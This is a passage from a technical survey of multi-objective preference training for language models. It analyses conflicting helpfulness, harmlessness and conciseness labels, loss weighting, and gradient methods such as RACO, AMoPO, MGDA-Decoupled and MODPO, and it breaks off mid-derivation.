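UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, with independent ratings on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Sun and colleagues note that these ratings often conflict. To build a DPO dataset for one dimension, a developer can mark the response rated higher on that dimension as the winner and leave out ties. Xie and colleagues choose winners in much the same way, using reward model scores for responses that the policy generates during training.

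### How much the labels conflict

The simplest measure of conflict between two dimensions is the share of pairs in which the winner on one is the loser on the other. Chen and colleagues report that this happens in 60% of their 92,858 Reddit pairs. Their conciseness label depends only on length, so annotators preferred the longer summary about 60% of the time.

Two unrelated dimensions would conflict on half of all pairs, so 60% is only moderately high. The baseline depends on the number of dimensions, since three unrelated dimensions would all agree on a quarter of the pairs and four would all agree on an eighth.

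Label errors push the measured rate towards one half. Suppose labellers pick the wrong winner with probability $e_1$ on one dimension and $e_2$ on the other, independently of each other. If the true conflict rate is $c$, the measured rate is

$$c_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If errors were equally likely on every pair, the agreement rates in BeaverTails would imply that about a quarter of individual labels are wrong on each dimension. These errors would make two dimensions that never conflict appear to conflict on 38% of pairs, and two that always conflict appear to conflict on only 62%. For the Reddit pairs, the length labels have no errors, but if a quarter of the quality labels were wrong, the true conflict rate would be 70%. Averaging several labels for each pair reduces this distortion.

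A conflict rate also doesn't measure how strong each dimension's preference is. If one summary is much better and only two words longer, the pair counts as a full conflict, although almost any weighting would favour the better summary. The covariance between the two rewards, used earlier to predict the direction of training, does reflect strength, but it requires rewards on a meaningful scale, which preference labels don't always provide.

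### Why equal weights may not count equally

The earlier point that consistent labels give a dimension more influence follows from solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gap. If labellers prefer the first response with probability $p$, the gap is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The gap is 2 at 88% and 4.6 at 99%, and at 100% it is infinite.

Labellers may disagree because two responses are nearly equal or because some labellers are careless, and the formula treats both cases alike. Suppose careful labellers prefer one response 88% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are random guesses. The preferred response is then chosen only 80% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4, so the dimension loses 30% of its influence even though its weight is unchanged.

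Labels from a fixed rule cause the opposite problem. If labellers prefer the longer of two summaries of the same post for quality 88% of the time, that corresponds to a quality gap of 2. For conciseness, the rule always selects the shorter one. Fitting a conciseness gap $g$ to these labels means minimising $-\log \sigma(g)$, which keeps falling as $g$ grows, so no finite gap is the best fit. Gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1 keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly.

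Suppose the developer stops at some point and adds the two learned rewards with equal weights. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each summary a probability of 50%, the results are:

| Steps spent fitting conciseness | Conciseness gap | Probability of the short summary | Weight on conciseness that would give 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 54% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 79% | 0.30 |
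| 1,000 | 6.9 | 92% | 0.22 |

Every row uses equal stated weights, but the final policy still depends on when the developer stopped fitting the conciseness reward. In a real network, regularisation and shared parameters may limit the gap, but its size still depends partly on incidental details of training. Any label made by comparing two fixed scores has the same problem, whether the scores are UltraFeedback ratings or come from a reward model.

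In general, if the learned reward for dimension $k$ is $s_k$ times the intended one, the weights act as though they were

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k s_k}{\sum_j w_j s_j},$$

and $\beta$ acts as though the developer had divided it by $\sum_j w_j s_j$. Inflated rewards therefore also weaken the KL penalty.

One remedy is to use soft labels. Instead of recording a certain win, the developer records a probability $q$ that the first response is better, and minimises

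$$-q \log \sigma(g) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-g).$$

This loss has its minimum at $g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $q = 0.88$, the conciseness gap settles at 2 however long training lasts, and at equal weights the two summaries are equally likely.

A single value of $q$ would still treat a summary that is one word shorter like one that is half as long. Sun and colleagues similarly criticize DPO's binary labels for putting all the probability on the winner and discarding the strength of the preference. For conciseness, the developer could set $q = \sigma(d/20)$, where $d$ is the number of words by which the first summary is shorter. A summary then wins with probability 52% if it is 2 words shorter, 73% if it is 20 words shorter, and 88% if it is 40 words shorter. The developer chooses the number 20 by judging how many words are worth one unit of reward. Differences between UltraFeedback ratings could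 set $q$ in the same way. The confidence scores from 0 to 3 that the BeaverTails crowdworkers gave with their labels could too, although someone would have to decide what probability each score stands for.

The other main remedy is to rescale the learned rewards before adding them. For example, a developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, compute each reward's standard deviation within each prompt, and divide the reward by the typical value. Measuring within prompts leaves out reward differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimal policy.

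Rescaling is especially useful for rewards that take different forms. In the QA-Feedback reward models that Zhou and colleagues describe, the relevance and factuality models each give +1 to every error-free part of a sentence and −1 to every part with an error. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single continuous score. If a developer adds up the points, an answer with ten such parts can score from −10 to +10 on factuality, and longer answers have a wider range.

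Lu and Jiang kept all their rewards between 0 and 1, and mostly calculated them by rule to avoid the errors of learned judges. But rewards with the same range can still influence the policy unequally. A reward that is 1 for nearly every response has little effect, whatever its weight. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation corrects this, but if the responses barely differ in accuracy, it also magnifies trivial differences and labelling errors until they count as much as large differences in completeness.

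### Keeping only the pairs on which the dimensions agree

Some developers try to avoid conflict between dimensions by selecting which preference pairs to train on. Xu and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the winner has a higher reward than the loser on every dimension. In HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, they found that 60% of pairs are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness.

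Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns methods with a margin reward, such as MODPO. For every pair, these methods raise the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The margin reward changes only the size of the step, making it larger if the winner is also preferred on the second dimension and smaller if the loser is. Xu and colleagues count a smaller step as a conflict, so by their definition a pair is free of conflict exactly when the same response is preferred on both dimensions.

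This does not guarantee that both dimensions will improve, because the proof treats each pair separately, while a training step on one pair also changes the network's responses to other prompts. A smaller step is not a fault, since it is how these methods account for the second dimension.

The experimental evidence is more persuasive. Xu and colleagues first trained a model for harmlessness, then continued with DPO on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. They used the harmlessness model's implicit reward to decide which pairs were consistent. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests the model handled safely. The win rate is how often a judge found the model's answers more helpful than those it gave before any preference training.

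| Helpfulness pairs used | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |

Filtering preserved harmlessness but lost about four fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may have caused this loss. However, training on the conflicting pairs alone produced a slightly larger gain than training on the full dataset, so those pairs must have contained much of what the model learned about helpfulness.

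Discarding conflicts can also remove the information needed to find a good compromise. In the earlier example with short, balanced and long answers, the accuracy and completeness labels conflict on all three possible pairs. A strict filter would leave no data, and the policy would stay at the reference. Yet at equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted optimum almost always gives the balanced answer and scores 0.22 higher than the reference on each dimension. The earlier demonstration with policies trained only on agreeing pairs also supports this conclusion.

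To avoid running short of data, Xu and colleagues generated eight new responses to each prompt and looked for consistent pairs among these and the original two. They then chose the consistent pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. Training on these pairs raised the win rate to 71.1%, close to the result with all the original pairs, and gave a harmless rate of 84.4%. The improvement therefore comes only partly from the filter, and partly from the new responses and larger gaps.

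They then added back some of the original pairs with mild conflicts. With 10% of such pairs, the win rate rose to 73.0% and the harmless rate fell to 82.1%. With 20%, the win rate rose to 74.3%, but the harmless rate fell to 75.0%.

The filter also depends on the reward models used to judge consistency. Xu and colleagues argue that small errors matter little because the filter uses only the sign of each gap, but the sign is easiest to get wrong when the gap is small. In their tests on HelpSteer2 with four different reward models, filtering raised the average of the harmless rate and the win rate from 65.7% to between 72.3% and 76.1%, depending on the reward model.

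Choosing which dimensions must agree for a pair to be kept also shifts the balance between them, in effect weighting the dimensions before the developer sets any weights. Xu and colleagues added truthfulness as a third objective and compared requiring agreement on all three dimensions with requiring it only on truthfulness and harmlessness. The second approach raised the harmless rate from 62.1% to 72.3% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 76.1% to 72.9%.

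## Adding the losses together

A developer who keeps the conflicting pairs needs some way to combine them. The simplest is to pool all the datasets and run ordinary DPO on the result. With loss weighting, the developer instead computes a DPO loss for each dataset and minimises the weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\pi_\theta) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}_k).$$

Pooling the datasets is the special case of adding weighted losses in which each dataset's weight is its share of all the pairs. Someone who pools 30,000 accuracy pairs with 10,000 completeness pairs gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, perhaps without realizing it. Neither pooling nor adding weighted losses requires a reward model, but in general neither reaches the weighted optimum, even with unlimited data.

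### Averaging probabilities instead of rewards

Suppose labellers compare a short answer with a long one equally often on every dimension. Let $p_k$ be the probability that they prefer the short answer on dimension $k$, and let $h$ be the short answer's lead in implicit reward. With unlimited labels, this pair adds the following to the weighted loss:

$$\sum_k w_k\big[-p_k \log \sigma(h) - (1-p_k)\log\sigma(-h)\big] = -\bar p \log\sigma(h) - (1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-h), \qquad \bar p = \sum_k w_k p_k.$$

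This is the soft-label loss described earlier, with the average probability as the label. Its minimum differs from the gap in the weighted reward:

$$h_{\text{loss}} = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \qquad h_{\text{reward}} = \sum_k w_k \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Loss weighting averages the probabilities and then converts the average into a reward gap, whereas the weighted reward requires converting each probability into a gap before averaging.

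In the gas question, the short answer leads by one unit on accuracy and the long one by two units on completeness. Labellers therefore prefer the short answer 73% of the time for accuracy and 12% of the time for completeness. With equal weights, these average 42.5%, so the long answer's fitted lead is 0.30, compared with 0.50 in the weighted reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, the long answer gets a probability of 65%, instead of the 73% it would get under the weighted reward.

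Both methods prefer the same answer here, as they always do for two equally weighted dimensions, because the sigmoid is symmetric. With unequal weights they can disagree. Suppose labellers prefer the short answer 99% of the time for accuracy and 10% of the time for completeness, and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The average probability is

$$\bar p = 0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.456,$$

which gives a fitted gap of −0.18 in favour of the long answer. The two reward gaps are 4.60 and −2.20, and their weighted average is +0.52, in favour of the short answer. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50% and $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted optimum chooses the short answer 99% of the time and the loss-weighted policy chooses it 15% of the time. The loss-weighted policy's KL-penalised score for the weighted reward is 0.40 below the maximum.

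The reversal happens because a probability can't exceed 1, however large the reward gap, so a dimension can move $\bar p$ away from one half by at most half its weight. For accuracy in this example, that is 0.2. If fewer than one in six labellers prefer the short answer for completeness, the long answer wins no matter how much more accurate the short one is.

This limit is useful when a dimension's labels exaggerate its importance. In the earlier example with a fixed rule for conciseness, adding the learned rewards gave the short summary a probability between 54% and 92%, depending on when training stopped. Under loss weighting at $\beta = 1$, its probability settles at 56%, the average of 100% for conciseness and 12% for quality.

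For small gaps the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the two methods give nearly the same result. In the example with short, balanced and long answers, the balanced answer leads at equal weights by 0.40 under loss weighting and by 0.50 in the weighted reward. At $\beta = 1$ this difference makes each dimension worse by only about 0.001.

Where the difference does matter, changing the weights generally won't remove it. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, the fitted gap of −0.18 is what the weighted reward would give if accuracy had a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.40. On a second prompt where the dimensions disagree by one unit each way, loss weighting is equivalent to giving accuracy a weight of 0.41. No single set of weights reproduces both gaps, so the policy is not optimal for any weighted reward. Every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weighted reward, so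 some other policy must do better than this one on both dimensions. MODPO, the margin method of Zhou and colleagues, targets the weighted reward itself.

### A vote count over responses

With three or more responses to a prompt, the averaged probabilities may not fit any single set of implicit rewards, so DPO finds the closest fit. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when labels depend on "hidden context", meaning information that affects the label but isn't given to the model, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. The result applies to rewards fitted to pooled data because the dimension behind each label is hidden context.

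The reason is visible in the derivative of the loss. Suppose the data cover all pairs of responses equally often and the policy can fit any rewards. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each implicit reward $s(y)$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \bar p(y \succ y').$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side rises with $s(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states the result for DPO. The ranking applies to the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference probability.

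A response's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of users have different rewards for three responses: 6, 1 and 4 in one group, and 3, 9 and 4 in the other. The second response has the highest average reward. But if the third response's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from preferring the second response to preferring the first, even with unlimited data. The same arithmetic applies to two equally weighted dimensions, so changing how the pairs are sampled can change which policy minimizes the loss. With one reward under the Bradley-Terry model, sampling has no such effect as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

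Their other example concerns responses that nobody likes very much. One third of readers give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but readers prefer a medium summary to either alternative 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks it first. Its lead in implicit reward is only about 0.01, so the policy would treat the three lengths almost equally, whereas medium summaries have a clearly lower average reward than the other two.

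According to *Distributional Preference Learning*, the Borda ranking also matches the average reward if the deviations from that average caused by hidden context are independent across responses and follow the same distribution. Conflicting dimensions will usually violate this condition, since a long answer tends to gain on completeness and lose on accuracy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that the worst-case loss of average utility under reinforcement learning from pooled preferences is unbounded if the comparison pairs are not independent draws from one distribution.

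To test the effect of pooling, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on HH-RLHF: one on its helpfulness labels, one on its harmlessness labels and one on both. They showed each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the three models were right 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time, respectively. Any compromise would probably land between the two extremes, and the experiment did not compare the combined model with a weighted sum of the two separate reward models. It therefore shows how much performance is lost by combining the dimensions, but not how much of that loss comes from averaging probabilities.

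Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons whose context is hidden. A developer with one dataset per dimension is in a better position because they know which dimension each label refers to. Loss weighting uses that information only to set how much each label counts.

If every pair has an independent label on each dimension, a direct method can recover the equally weighted reward by keeping only the pairs on which all the labels agree. The odds that the short answer is the unanimous winner are

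$$\prod_k \frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \exp\Big(\sum_k \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\Big),$$

so DPO on these pairs fits the sum of the reward gaps. For two dimensions this is twice the equally weighted gap, and doubling $\beta$ in the loss corrects for it. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, the labels agree on the short answer 9.9% of the time and on the long one 0.9% of the time. The log-odds are 2.40, which is exactly 4.60 − 2.20.

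In this example, the method discards 89% of the labelled pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct loss that converges to the right policy can use the labels that disagree. The method also depends on random variation in the labels. If the dimensions disagree about a pair every time, as they can with rule-based labels or fixed scores, the method has no unanimous labels to learn from.

### When the gradients conflict

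Loss weighting can also make some dimensions worse on the way to the minimum. The gradient $g_k$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss for dimension $k$ rises fastest. If a training step subtracts a small multiple of an update $d$ from the parameters, loss $k$ falls at the rate $\langle g_k, d\rangle$, the inner product of $g_k$ and $d$. Ordinary loss weighting uses the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_k w_k g_k$ as the update, so the step makes dimension $k$ worse when $\langle g_k, g_0\rangle$ is negative.

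When two dimensions disagree on a pair, their DPO gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions. The dimension that prefers the short answer has the gradient $-\sigma(-h)\nabla h$ and the other has $\sigma(h)\nabla h$, so no update can lower both losses on that pair. Over a batch, the gradients are usually not exact opposites, because the dimensions agree on some pairs and disagree to different degrees on others, so an update that lowers both losses may exist.

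When no direction lowers all the losses at once, to a first approximation, the current parameters are Pareto-critical. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

$$\sum_k \lambda_k g_k = 0 \quad \text{for some } \lambda_k \geq 0 \text{ with } \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

Every Pareto-optimal point satisfies this condition, but so do many other points. A point satisfies it if the gradient of any one loss is zero, even if that loss is only at a local minimum or on a plateau.

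The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes as its update the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. That vector lowers every loss until training reaches a Pareto-critical point, where it becomes zero. The user has no control over which point that is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed a compromise that keeps the update near the weighted gradient. They used equal weights, but the same formula works for others:

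$$\max_d\; \min_k\; \langle g_k, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \leq c\,\|g_0\|.$$

Among all updates within a certain distance of $g_0$, this one gives the most improvement to the loss that improves least. At $c = 0$ it is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows it approaches MGDA. The solution has the form

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = \sum_k p_k g_k,$$

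where the correction weights $p_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The algorithm only has to search for these few numbers, not for a direction among billions of parameters.

Liu and colleagues illustrated the benefit with an artificial problem in which one loss forms a steep valley. Ordinary gradient descent with the Adam optimiser got stuck from two of five starting points, bouncing between the valley walls. The conflict-averse method avoided this, but it needs a separate gradient for each loss, which adds computation at every step.

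### How RACO limits the correction

The correction weights can differ greatly from the weights that the user chose. RACO, the method that Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, therefore caps them. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss and gradient for each dimension on a batch of pairs.
2. Form the weighted gradient $g_0$ from the user's weights.
3. Find the correction weights $p_k$ of the conflict-averse method.
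4. Replace each $p_k$ by the smaller of $p_k$ and $w_k$.
5. Combine the gradients with these clipped weights, rescale the result to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, and add it to $g_0$.

Suppose the network has only two parameters, with an accuracy gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a completeness gradient of $(-2, 1)$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted gradient is $(0.8, 1)$. A small gradient descent step lowers the accuracy loss at a rate of $2 \times 0.8 + 1 = 2.6$ but raises the completeness loss at a rate of 0.6.

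With $c = 0.8$, the conflict-averse method finds correction weights of about 0.19 for accuracy and 0.81 for completeness. These give the update $(0, 1.64)$, which lowers both losses equally fast. Clipping leaves the accuracy weight unchanged and reduces the completeness weight to 0.30. The correction then points less strongly away from accuracy, and the update becomes $(0.37, 1.93)$.

| Update | Fall in accuracy loss | Fall in completeness loss | Fall in weighted loss | Fall in weighted loss per unit of update length |
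|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | 2.60 | −0.60 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Conflict-averse | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| RACO | 2.67 | 1.19 | 2.23 | 1.13 |

RACO appears to beat the weighted gradient on every loss, but its update is about 50% longer. At equal length, the weighted gradient always lowers the weighted loss fastest, because it is by definition the direction of steepest descent. RACO's advantage here is a better balance between the dimensions, and it loses less speed than the unclipped correction does.

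Clipping has no effect in some cases of severe conflict. If the conflict-averse method puts all its correction weight on one dimension, clipping that weight doesn't change the direction, and the rescaling restores the original length.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to critical points of the weighted loss. They assume that the gradients don't change too abruptly, that the step size $\eta$ is small enough and that $c$ is below 1. After $T$ steps, the smallest weighted gradient so far satisfies

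$$\min_{0 \leq t < T} \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_w(\theta_t)\|^2 \leq \frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

The proof works because the correction is always shorter than the weighted gradient, so it can't reverse the descent on the weighted loss. The weighted gradient is zero at any limit point of training, so that point is Pareto-critical, with the user's weights as the $\lambda_k$. Liu and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for the unclipped method with equal weights.

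Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same limit points. The bound is tightest for ordinary gradient descent, where $c = 0$, and is 2.8 times looser at $c = 0.8$. RACO changes the path of training, but its target is still averaged probabilities instead of the weighted reward. If the policy can represent any distribution and all the pairs carry noisy labels, the DPO losses are convex in the implicit rewards, and every method that fully minimises the weighted loss ends at the same policy. A real network can have many critical points, and training usually stops long before it reaches one, so the path may still affect the final policy.

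Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a Pareto-critical point need not be Pareto optimal. They also assume exact gradients over the whole dataset in their proof, whereas real training uses small random batches. The proof does not establish how many pairs are needed for good results on new prompts.

They prove separately that, for two dimensions, clipping guarantees a larger reduction in the weighted loss per step than the unclipped method. They illustrate this with a small policy and two prompts on which the dimensions disagree, giving a minor dimension a weight of 0.05 and a major one 0.95.

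| Method | Minor loss after 1 step | Major loss after 1 step | Weighted loss after 1 step | Weighted loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Conflict-averse | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

At the start, the minor loss was 1.41, the major loss 0.41 and the weighted loss 0.46. RACO lowered the weighted loss most in one step, but it raised the minor loss by more than gradient descent did. Clipping therefore removes the unclipped method's protection for dimensions with little weight. After 100 steps, gradient descent had the lowest weighted loss. The lowest value any policy can reach in this example is 0.20.

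### RACO on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with ordinary loss weighting and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. For Reddit summaries, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on quality and conciseness, with quality weights from 0.2 to 0.8. They scored each dimension by averaging, over 2,000 held-out pairs, the sigmoid of the winner's log-probability minus the loser's. RACO had the best trade-offs for both models. With a quality weight of 0.8 on Llama, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

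This measure is a poor test of how well a method handles conflict. On a conflicting pair, the winner for quality is the loser for conciseness, so the two scores add up to 1 whatever the policy does. Both averages can rise together only through the pairs on which the dimensions agree, about 40% of this dataset. RACO's better trade-off must therefore come from ranking those pairs more firmly.

In a second test, two judge models scored new summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness to the source. RACO again had the best trade-offs, especially at uneven weights. This is stronger evidence because the test scored text the policies wrote.

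In the safety experiment, they trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 then compared the methods' answers on both qualities, giving priority to harmlessness. The table shows how often it chose RACO's answers over those of each of the two competing methods.

| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3-4B instruct | Qwen3-4B base | Gemma 3 4B instruct |
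|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9%, 78.9% | 57.8%, 43.4% | 47.6%, 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.6%, 59.0% | 64.5%, 49.4% | 48.8%, 47.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.0%, 66.3% | 53.6%, 54.2% | 54.8%, 63.9% |

RACO did better on the Gemma base model, with win rates between 59.0% and 76.5% at helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.8. All six results below 50% occurred at weights of 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's priorities. When harmlessness has a high weight, RACO scores slightly lower than its competitors on harmlessness but much higher on helpfulness.

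Chance may also explain some of the differences. The percentages match counts out of 166 prompts, which would give each win rate a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Most results between 42% and 58% would then be indistinguishable from a tie, and RACO would have clearly won several comparisons and clearly lost none.

Chen and colleagues also chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruct models to 0.8 for the base models. Varying $c$ within a narrow range around 0.4 changed the summarisation results little. A larger $c$ slightly improved quality but made the summaries longer.

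### AMoPO and its sampled weights

AMoPO (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) also minimises a weighted sum of losses, but it drops the reference policy from each loss and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, following an earlier method called SimPO. It rewrites the prompt for each dimension, using a template that names the dimension and gives a score for it.

With templates, a policy that could represent any distribution could learn a separate behaviour for each template, so the losses wouldn't compete and their weights wouldn't matter. Any compromise arises because the templates share one network. The algorithm as written also keeps the same winner for each pair under every template, so the losses never contain the same pair in opposite order.

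AMoPO can set the weights automatically. For each dimension, it calculates the mean and variance of the probabilities the model gives the tokens in the stored responses. It draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, then converts the numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Dimensions on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight. The effect is small, since draws of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 become weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Confidence is also a questionable guide to importance, because the model may be least confident on the dimension that most needs work.

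The experiments used HelpSteer2 with three dimensions: helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two general benchmarks that measure win rates against versions of GPT-4.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B model | Arena-Hard, 7B model | AlpacaEval 2, 14B model | Arena-Hard, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 66.8% |
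| SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| MODPO | 52.8% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 68.8% |
| AMoPO | 58.5% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 73.4% |

AMoPO did best throughout, but on the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO achieved most of the same improvement over DPO with a single objective. On the 14-billion-parameter model, AMoPO's lead over SimPO was larger, about 5 points on both benchmarks.

The sampled weights made little difference for these two models, changing the win rates by between −0.8 and +0.9 points compared with fixed equal weights. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they added 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding a useful direction for improvement. They trained only on HelpSteer2 and warn that the normal distribution may not suit other dimensions.

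### MGDA-Decoupled and the size of each loss

Ordinary MGDA has a weakness that matters when one loss is nearly flat. Because it looks for the shortest combined gradient, it gives most of the weight to the smallest gradient, and it can stall while another loss is still large. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, address this by dividing each gradient by its loss before choosing the coefficients:

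$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_n \geq 0}\; \Big\| \sum_k c_k\, \frac{g_k}{\mathcal{L}_k} \Big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k = 1.$$

The method then applies these coefficients to the original gradients. A dimension gets a larger coefficient if its loss is large relative to its gradient, which is meant to indicate that it has more room to improve. The user doesn't choose any weights.

The first test of MGDA-Decoupled was an artificial problem with two losses, one much steeper than the other. The method reached the solution in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights, and ordinary MGDA stalled. Both losses have their minimum at the same point, so the problem tests speed without requiring any compromise between them.

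When the objectives really conflict, applying the coefficients to the original gradients removes the guarantee that every loss falls. For the earlier gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, with an accuracy loss of 0.6 and a completeness loss of 0.3, the coefficients are 0.70 and 0.30, and the update is about $(0.81, 1)$. This update raises the completeness loss at a rate of 0.62 and is almost the same as the weighted gradient in the RACO example. Ordinary MGDA would use the update $(0, 1)$, which lowers both losses.

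When two gradients are exact opposites, ordinary MGDA stops, but MGDA-Decoupled keeps lowering the larger loss, which raises the smaller one. If the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the losses are again 0.6 and 0.3, the coefficients are two thirds and one third, and the update is $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$. The method therefore moves along the set of Pareto-critical points towards equal losses.

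Equal losses are not necessarily a fair compromise, because the lowest possible DPO loss depends on how noisy the labels are. The loss starts at 0.69. If labellers prefer the better response 73% of the time, even a perfect fit has a loss of 0.58, and at 88% agreement the minimum is 0.37. Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that DPO losses are comparable because they all have the same form, and they treat the minimum as roughly zero. A dimension with noisier labels can therefore receive extra weight for having a high loss, even when training can't reduce that loss any further.

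The main experiment used UltraFeedback ratings for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with UltraFeedback's highest-rated responses. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 points for Qwen compared with the untrained models. For Gemma, it was the only method with a statistically significant overall improvement.

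MGDA-Decoupled scored only 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than equally weighted losses on each of the four dimensions, for both models. The significance tests compared each method with the untrained model, so these small differences could be due to chance. There may also have been little conflict between the objectives for the method to resolve. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that honesty and truthfulness often go together, that all four datasets come from the same pool of responses, and that a large KL penalty makes the gradients more alike. They used a penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ because training was unstable at lower values.

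## Training on one dataset and entering the others as a margin

Zhou and colleagues' Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) trains the policy on preference pairs from one dimension and includes the other dimensions as an offset in the loss.

### From the weighted reward to a loss

The derivation follows the same steps as for DPO, with the weighted reward in place of a single one. It begins by writing the weighted reward in terms of the weighted optimum:

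$$\sum_{j} w_j\, r_j(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x).$$

Now choose a dimension $k$ that has a preference dataset and a positive weight, and solve for its reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, r_j(x,y) + \beta \log Z_w(x)\right].$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model for the labels in $\mathcal{D}_k$ cancels the normalising term, as it did for DPO:

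$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \big(r_j(x,y_1) - r_j(x,y_2)\big)\right]\right).$$

In training, the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of the unknown $\pi_w$, and learned rewards $\hat r_j$ take the place of the true ones. With $s_\theta$ for the implicit reward, as before, making the observed labels as likely as possible means minimising

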